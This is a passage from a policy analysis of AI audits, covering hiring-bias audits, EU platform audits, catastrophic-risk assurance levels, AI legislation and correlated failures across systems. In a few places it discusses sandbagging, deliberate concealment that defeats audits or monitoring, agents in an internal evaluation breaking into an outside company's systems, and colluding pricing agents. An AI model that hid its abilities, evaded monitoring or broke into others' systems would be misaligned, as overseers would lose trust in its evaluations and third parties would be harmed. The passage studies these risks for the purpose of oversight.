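Many of the published audits provide little evidence about bias. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so such an audit can't find bias in the tool.

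Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%. If all 20 were women who advanced, it would be 60 out of 120, or 50%. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere between 0.67 and 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of unknowns, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure was 28%.

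Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the measure for scoring tools, the share of each group above the median, can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the scores. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, a man is four times as likely as a woman to get an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they had no obvious interest in criticising the measure.

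### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

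If all 17 were real, the department found about 6% of them. Suppose an employer without an audit has a 1% chance of a review each year, a review finds the violation 6% of the time, and the city always imposes the maximum fine. The employer's expected fine is then about $330 a year, which is almost certainly less than an audit costs. Even if the city reviewed every employer every year, the expected fine would be only about $33,000.

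Better hotline staff would probably have made little difference. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and never checked whether its system recorded them properly. The Comptroller was right to criticise this, but job seekers have little basis for a complaint if they don't know that a tool is biased or whether the law applies to it. The more useful recommendation was to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

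The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools. It has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive generally, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear whether that will extend to hiring tools. Under Local Law No. 25 of 2026, the city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

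### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the company's compliance with its duties under the Act, including content moderation, advertising transparency, data access, and the yearly assessment and reduction of systemic risks. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The company later has to publish the audit results.

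The Act has stricter independence rules than Local Law 144. An auditor can't sell the company other services on the same subjects in the year before or after the audit, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that the experiment in Gujarat replaced.

Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms had done most of the auditing, and several reports found breaches of specific duties. Terzis and colleagues had warned earlier that year that traditional auditors might reduce auditing to standard checklists, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could crowd out more ambitious research. The Act makes it easy to audit by checklist, because it requires companies to study risks from their algorithms but doesn't say how. An auditor can confirm that a company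 assessed its effects on elections, consulted experts and kept the paperwork without finding out whether the assessment was correct.

Article 40 of the Act also lets researchers approved by a regulator request a platform's data to study systemic risks, and the platform must supply the data or an effective alternative. Terzis and colleagues say it is less clear whether researchers can also get access to the algorithms and the systems that run them. Trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority, can report individual posts but have no direct power to examine how a platform chooses what to show.

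Platforms also have to publish data about their moderation decisions. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 study that found inconsistencies between platforms in the EU's public database of these decisions. An auditor who compares two platforms' figures might therefore find differences that come from how the platforms count decisions rather than how they moderate content.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million after a two-year case. The Commission objected to X's misleading blue check marks, its inadequate advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. It could establish all three without showing that X had made public debate worse.

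### Why is harm to public debate so hard to measure?

An auditor can check for hiring bias by comparing women's results with men's. When a platform affects a whole country's public debate, there is no unaffected country to compare it with, and people disagree about what better debate would look like. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one for three months. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes barely changed. Whether the algorithm was harmful depends on which of these results matters most, and three months may be too short to show a slow effect.

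Auditors therefore measure things that are easier to count, such as how quickly a platform removes illegal posts, how often its moderators make mistakes, or what share of views goes to false content. Estimating the share of views requires a large sample. If about 0.1% of views go to false posts, and the auditor wants to know the share to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers must check about 384,000 randomly chosen views. At 50 cents each, that would cost $192,000, which a very large platform can easily afford. But someone still has to decide what counts as false, and the result shows how often people saw false posts, not whether they believed them.

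These figures are most useful for tracking a single platform over time. If the share of views going to false posts doubles after a change to the algorithm, the platform should explain why, even if nobody can say how much damage the extra views did.

### What should a better rule require?

An audit rule for diffuse harm should not let companies decide whether it applies to them. For hiring, a law could cover any tool that scores, ranks or rejects applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would have to file any claim to an exemption, and the regulator would check a random sample of these claims. The regulator could also ask vendors who their customers are. Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors behind the audits they collected, so this would probably be quicker than searching thousands of employers' websites. New York City can regulate its employers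 but not vendors based elsewhere, so this works better as a state or national law.

A broader rule would cost more, and small employers would reasonably object to paying for a yearly audit. Regulating vendors would reduce the cost. If 1,000 employers use the same tool and an audit costs $20,000, auditing each employer would cost $20 million. One thorough audit of the vendor's combined records for $200,000, plus audits of 50 randomly chosen employers, would cost $1.2 million. The employer audits would still be necessary to find employers that set the tool's cut-off in a way that produces bias.

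Some states have avoided the cost of audits by requiring disclosure instead. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses, but doesn't require a bias audit. Illinois requires notice and prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, whether or not the employer intended it. Notice may help someone with a disability ask for another kind of assessment, but it does little about a gap of one percentage point. The Illinois prohibition is stronger, but enforcing it requires someone to collect the statistics first.

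Employers also object that a published audit can be used against them in court. In December 2025, New York State enacted a law under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone, which may lead to more claims, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Federal agencies have moved the other way since an April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority. Shielding audited employers from lawsuits would encourage publication but, like California's legal benefit, could reward lenient auditors. It would be better for auditors to send every report directly to the regulator, so that employers couldn't suppress bad ones.

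Gerchick and colleagues, like Raji and colleagues, want a central register of audits. Theirs would be public, keep old reports available, and require a standard format that includes the tool's version number and the dates of the data. The regulator should also require the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the selection rates at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Some uncertainty will remain, because some applicants won't state their race or sex and the city doesn't let auditors guess it.

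The strongest objection to a standard measure is that companies will learn to do well on it without reducing the harm. Burnat and Davidson simulate a platform that calculates five defensible versions of the same figure and reports the most favourable. If the versions typically differ from the truth by four percentage points, the reported figure will be too favourable by nearly five points on average. Fixing the definition in advance prevents this, but a company can still improve the audited number and neglect everything else. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.79 might adjust the cut-off until the ratio reaches 0.81. An auditor could discourage this by reporting the standard measure every year and adding a test the company doesn't know about beforehand, such as running the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

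## How should rare catastrophic harm be audited?

An auditor who suspects a hiring tool of bias can count thousands of applicants, but an auditor of catastrophic harm has almost nothing to count. If 100 similar AI models each ran for a year without a disaster, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk per model is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a disaster, and developers replace their models long before that.

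Auditors have to look for conditions that could lead to a disaster, such as a missing safeguard. Regulators have to fine firms for those conditions, because a firm may not be able to pay a fine after the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that the threat of a later fine may not be credible, because firms would abandon the technology wherever they could after a disaster, and a tax at that point would not change what they did.

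### Why the average misleads

Earlier sections measured catastrophic harm by its average, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 billion counted as a loss of $50 million. The average is a poor guide when losses have a fat tail, meaning that their probability falls slowly as they get larger. The table compares two invented risks.

| Size of loss | Yearly chance, fat tail | Adds to the average | Yearly chance, thinner tail | Adds to the average |
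|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1m | 1 in 1,000 | $1m |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1m | 1 in 100,000 | $0.1m |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $1m | 1 in 10 million | $0.01m |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | $1m | 1 in 1 billion | $0.001m |
| Total | | $4m | | $1.1m |

With the fat tail, three-quarters of the average comes from losses of $10 billion or more, and someone who watched for a century would have about a 99% chance of seeing none of them. The fat-tailed average also depends on the largest loss included. Adding losses of $10 trillion and $100 trillion would raise it to $6 million and leave the other average almost unchanged.

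The economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger version of this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and their uncertainty about that estimate means they should assign more probability to extreme outcomes. If the harm from losing income also grows without limit as income approaches zero, the expected harm can become infinite, and society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

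William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that Weitzman's result requires both a very fat tail and extreme aversion to very low consumption. Taken literally, the result would also justify unlimited spending on each of the many remote dangers with a fat tail. Robert Pindyck showed the same year that if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that a practical calculation needs some limit, but the answer then depends heavily on which limit the analyst picks.

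The critics are right that a fat tail doesn't make every precaution worthwhile. But their argument doesn't justify using a simple average either, because a regulator who leaves out the worst cases has also chosen a limit. In a 2024 article on what he calls algorithmic black swans, the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. He wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to put more weight on the worst outcomes. A regulator could at least publish the result under several limits, to show how much the decision to require audits depends on that choice.

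### Irreversible harm and slower adoption

If a disaster can't be undone, waiting has value because society may learn more before it commits. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. In one of their examples, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning.

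In the model, society learns by waiting. Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous and λ the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, so μ falls from its starting value μ₀ according to

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Let η be the chance that a sector can't switch back. The sector should adopt the technology when

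extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if a disaster traps the sector)

Sectors where the technology could do little damage should therefore adopt it first. In the paper's main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be trapped. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the table applies the paper's formula to two rates of improvement for the new one.

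| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Best share of sectors using it, if it improves 2.6% a year | Best share, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, society should adopt a technology that improves faster more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay matters little by comparison. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption, though some delay is still worthwhile.

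Firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax that varied by sector could correct both problems, but the regulator would need to know the damage in each sector. A cruder option is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

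The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the values that determine the best path are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Joshua Gans, in a commentary reprinted in the Oman Observer as *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), draws nearly the opposite lesson from irreversibility and recommends small trials while the damage can still be contained.

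Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about dangers both by expanding its technology and by letting time pass, and that may know more than the regulator. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. The firm may always go slower. In the model, it has more to gain from expansion than society does, or less to lose, so the regulator has no reason to object when the firm wants to slow down. Audits could supply some of the information for adjusting the cap.

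A harder objection to waiting decades is that someone else may not wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) describes a regulator that promises both to limit the monthly chance of catastrophe and to keep the delay short enough that a rival can't take the lead. The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposes a limit of about 1% a month for each company and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

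Development in the scenario takes 18 months at full speed and 30 months with a year's delay. The final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17 months, even with all the company's computing power. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not both meet the limit and finish within 30 months. One way to do both is to start with only safety research, then repeat the usual development path while putting all spare computing power into more safety research. If safety research were just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose about 13% of the value of five years of service. These numbers rest on one group's judgments rather than on measurements.

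Third-party assessors would have to enforce such a limit by auditing a company's models and safeguards, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the company's risk is low enough. A company with a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and a company with twice that monthly risk still has a 78% chance.

### What is a passed audit worth?

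Suppose 1% of systems are unsafe and an audit catches 60% of them. Of 10,000 systems, 100 are unsafe. The audit catches 60, and the other 40 pass along with the 9,900 safe ones. A system that has passed therefore still has a 40 in 9,940 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.4%. If r is the probability before the audit and d is the detection rate, the probability after a pass is

r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + 1 − r)

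| Detection rate | Chance that a system is unsafe after passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80% |
| 60% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

The 60% is the value Bova et al. use in their model of auditors. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for dangerous abilities in AI models, and it may be lowest where it matters most. A model can perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An audit that misses this is more likely to pass a dangerous model than one that is merely careless.

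Passing an audit can also do harm if people rely on the result too much. If the developer relaxed its other safeguards after passing, and this made each unsafe system 2.5 times as likely to cause a disaster, the 40 unsafe systems that passed would together be as dangerous as the original 100.

Still, in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, passing an audit with a 60% detection rate would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to 9%. It would take about 18 years without a disaster to learn as much. This comparison isn't in their paper, and it assumes that auditors could find the danger by examining today's systems, which may not be true of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

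### When does blocking a release make sense?

Let H be the expected external harm from releasing an unsafe system, and V the value of the release to society apart from that harm. If r is the probability that the system is unsafe, the regulator should block it when

r × H > V

An audit matters because it changes r. Real audits also fail some safe systems. If 5% of safe systems fail, the audit fails 495 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones out of the 10,000. The table assumes a release is worth $1 billion to society.

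| What the regulator knows | Chance that the system is unsafe | Block if the harm from an unsafe system exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1% | $100 billion |
| It failed the audit | 10.8% | $9.3 billion |
| It passed the audit | 0.42% | $236 billion |

If the harm is below $9.3 billion, the regulator should allow even the systems that fail, so the audit doesn't affect which systems are released. Between $9.3 billion and $100 billion, the audit lets the regulator block the riskiest systems. Between $100 billion and $236 billion, the regulator would otherwise have to block every system, and the audit lets it allow those that pass. Above $236 billion, passing the audit isn't enough, and only a better audit or a safer system would justify a release.

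Suppose an unsafe system has a one in ten chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, so that the expected harm H is $50 billion. Releasing every system without an audit is worth $500 million per system on average. Auditing every system and blocking those that fail is worth about $745 million per system. The extra $245 million would pay for a very expensive audit.

The main drawback is false alarms. About nine out of ten blocked systems in this example are safe, and their users lose the benefits. One remedy is to make the block temporary. If a failed system needs a month of further tests, and the delay costs society $50 million instead of $1 billion, holding it back makes sense once the harm from an unsafe system exceeds about $460 million. A delay can also be reversed, while a catastrophe may be irreversible.

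A second audit can reduce the number of safe systems wrongly blocked or the number of unsafe systems missed. If a second team re-examined only the systems that failed, using equally good but independent tests, about 36 unsafe systems and 25 safe ones would fail again. Most blocked systems would then be unsafe, but 24 unsafe systems that failed the first audit would pass the second. If the team instead re-examined the systems that passed, it would catch 24 more unsafe ones and wrongly block about 470 safe ones. Re-examining the systems that passed is usually better when the harm is catastrophic. Both approaches require the two teams to use different methods, because a second team that ran the same tests would mostly repeat the first team's mistakes. Kolt likewise recommends that regulators combine strategies that are unlikely to fail together.

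### What each assurance level can rule out

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that differ in how much the auditor can see and for how long. The table shows what an audit at each level could find and what it could miss. The costs are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it can't rule out |
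|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Test access to several versions of one system, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper technical access, safety records and staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from many; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
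| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or the hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks have never thought of |

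Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They think level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment begins soon, though they are uncertain about both. Someone other than the company would have to pay a level 3 auditor, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed.

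The audits now available fall far short of what catastrophic harm calls for. Suppose 1% of systems are unsafe, half of those are dangerous because of something the company has hidden, and a level 1 audit catches 60% of the others. The audit then catches 30% of unsafe systems, and a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 1% to 0.7%. In a level 1 report, auditors might write that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the system can't help with them.

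A pass at any level also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safeguards and type of release it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when there is a material change to any of them. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between yearly audits.

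### Auditing models before their release

Many proposals would start AI audits when a product is released, but a company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An audit that began only when OpenAI was ready to release a model would have come too late to protect the outsiders who were harmed.

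Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a capable model, which builds up each month it runs, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both begin inside the company, which helps to explain why release is the wrong starting point for audits. A pause in training removes only the second danger, so an auditor would still need to check how staff use the existing models.

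A company's public product may also be its best-behaved system. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep research models, early versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than customers get. They recommend that auditors compare the company's total computing power with its reported uses, because a large amount of unexplained computing power could mean there is an undisclosed model. This is technically difficult, and at levels 1 and 2 auditors would mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

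In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). They wanted Congress to make independent audits mandatory because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. But requiring an audit before every experiment would mean auditors had to approve thousands of small changes. It would be more practical to audit a company's containment and monitoring before it first gives a model tools that can reach outside systems, and again when the model's abilities increase substantially.

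### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The other two states' laws broadly follow this definition.

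The definition is narrower than catastrophic harm in the economic sense. A $900 million loss could bankrupt a small developer and still not count, and a slow loss of trust in elections would presumably never count. Its advantage is that an auditor knows which dangers to look for.

| Rule | Outside audit | Largest fine | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | In force |
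| New York RAISE Act | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Adopted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, every year, with continuing checks on the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Not as a general rule | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

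Under California's SB 53, large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Officials in both states rely mainly on what companies tell them. Illinois will have auditors check companies, but the first audits are more than a year away.

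The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, large developers would need an independent audit every year, and government-licensed private verification organisations would also continuously assess very large developers. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says that large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

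The bill's original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trahan released an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, but did not release the full text. This matters most for Illinois, because replacing its audits with weaker federal ones would leave outsiders worse off.

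OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that proposed auditing covered models before release rather than once a year, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form the new majorities' work on AI will take. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

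The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, but a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluators in many cases. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

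### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose a safeguard against weapons misuse costs a developer $10 million a year. The developer will drop the safeguard if it expects to pay less than that in fines, unless something else deters it. Suppose also that a yearly audit has a 60% chance of finding that the safeguard is missing, and that without an audit officials have a 10% chance of finding out, perhaps from an employee. The next table uses these figures.

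| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of discovery | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1m | 10% | $0.1m |
| New York, first violation | $1m | 10% | $0.1m |
| Illinois, first violation | $1m | 60% | $0.6m |
| Illinois, later violation | $3m | 60% | $1.8m |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 30 days | $30m | 60% | $18m |
| EU, developer with a turnover of €20 billion | €600m | 10% | €60m |

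None of the state fines comes close to $10 million for a single violation. In Illinois, a $3 million fine wouldn't outweigh the saving even if the auditor never missed anything. The state would have to treat the missing safeguard as at least seven separate violations. The federal bill's daily fine and the EU's percentage fine are both large enough in these examples, because the daily fine grows with the length of the violation and the percentage fine grows with the size of the company.

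The Illinois audits could still be useful despite the weak state fines, because an auditor's report could alert customers, insurers and federal officials. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. A developer with $2 billion in government and corporate contracts might well keep a $10 million safeguard to avoid losing those contracts. The report would have this effect only if it reached those customers and they cared about a danger that mostly threatens other people.

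Delaying a model's release is probably the strongest deterrent. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, a 60% chance of a one-month delay costs the developer $60 million on average, six times the $10 million it saves by dropping the safeguard. A delay also prevents the harm while the developer fixes the problem.

The three state laws rely on disclosure and fines instead of approval before release. According to the policy tracker PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that broke such an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million and criminal charges. But *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending". In the earlier example, a system that fails its audit has an 11% chance of being unsafe. That is more than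 enough to justify a month's delay, but it might not meet the bill's definition.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed private verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has an obvious interest in the scheme, but its criticism is sound. A regulator could have the power to order a short hold after any failed audit, with a quick second examination by a different team. Longer bans would need stronger evidence, to limit the damage from false alarms.

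## How can audits find harm that many systems cause together?

Suppose ten hospitals use AI software to schedule emergency care, and auditors correctly report that each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 10⁻²⁰. If every failure comes from one faulty component that all ten use, the chance is 1%. The ten reports would look the same in both cases, because each describes only one hospital.

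Most real cases lie in between. The table varies what engineers call the beta factor, the share of failures that come from the shared component.

| Share of failures from the shared component | Chance that a given hospital fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Suppose ten hospitals use AI systems that share a component, and each hospital has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. One hospital failing alone might cost the public $10 million, because its neighbours can take the patients, but all ten failing at once might cost $5 billion. Adding up the ten audit reports gives an expected loss of $1 million a year. If a tenth of each hospital's failures come from the shared component and hit all ten at once, joint failure adds about $5 million a year that the reports leave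 out.

Separate audits can even increase this systemic harm. If every auditor recommended the most reliable supplier, each hospital's own risk would fall, but all ten would depend on the same company.

### Shared components and shared mistakes

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. An auditor visiting one of those hospitals beforehand would probably have found well-regarded security software, correctly installed. Most AI deployments similarly depend on models from a few companies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) warns that a minor defect in such a model can spread to every product built on it.

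Economists call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that each firm can have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm even when the firms would make better decisions collectively with separate, less accurate methods. Suppose two employers hire from the same applicants using the same ranking. The second to hire gets the algorithm's runner-up. A separate evaluator might make more mistakes overall but could notice a good applicant the algorithm had overlooked.

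Language models from different suppliers also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The rate by chance would be a third, because each question had three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. On the first set, models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, after adjusting for accuracy. A hospital that buys its backup system from a second supplier may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

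Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. In all three cases, an audit of any one employer would find that it interviewed a quarter of applicants. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes alone.

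Researchers disagree about how much monoculture in hiring harms society. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that it can help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs either way and those with offers have more choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare in the hiring market it models. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that Peng and Garg also found more variable outcomes for high-risk applicants. An average can hide the harm to people whom every employer rejects. Peng and Garg's argument also doesn't apply to the hospitals, because joint failure reduces the total amount of care.

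Measurements of shared mistakes are also open to challenge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that two models may err together only because some questions are hard. Suppose two models always answer easy questions correctly and have a 50% chance on hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model errs on 25% of the questions, so if their errors were independent, both would err on 6.25%. In fact both err on 12.5%, although neither affects the other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement in earlier studies disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected.

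Jo and colleagues' second experiment showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes seemed to come from hard questions. The similarity became visible as they added other companies' models to the comparison. They couldn't tell whether similarity or hard questions explained the shared mistakes in the full set.

If ten hospitals make the same mistake on the same day, the public suffers the same loss whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the hospitals' models share a flaw from training, a different model may help. If the case is hard for every model, the hospitals need a person or another method to handle it.

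### Agents that react to one another

AI agents can also cause harm through their interactions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should compete. They warn that developers test systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

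Suppose two shops let agents set the price of the same product. Each agent raises its price by 1% whenever the rival has matched its last increase, and otherwise returns to the rival's price. Against a rival with a fixed price of $11, the agent stays near $11. When the two agents compete with each other, they match every increase and the price keeps climbing. An auditor who tested either agent only against fixed prices would find nothing wrong.

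Small errors can also accumulate. If a job passes through 20 agents that each get their step right 99% of the time, and none checks the others, the finished job is right only 82% of the time.

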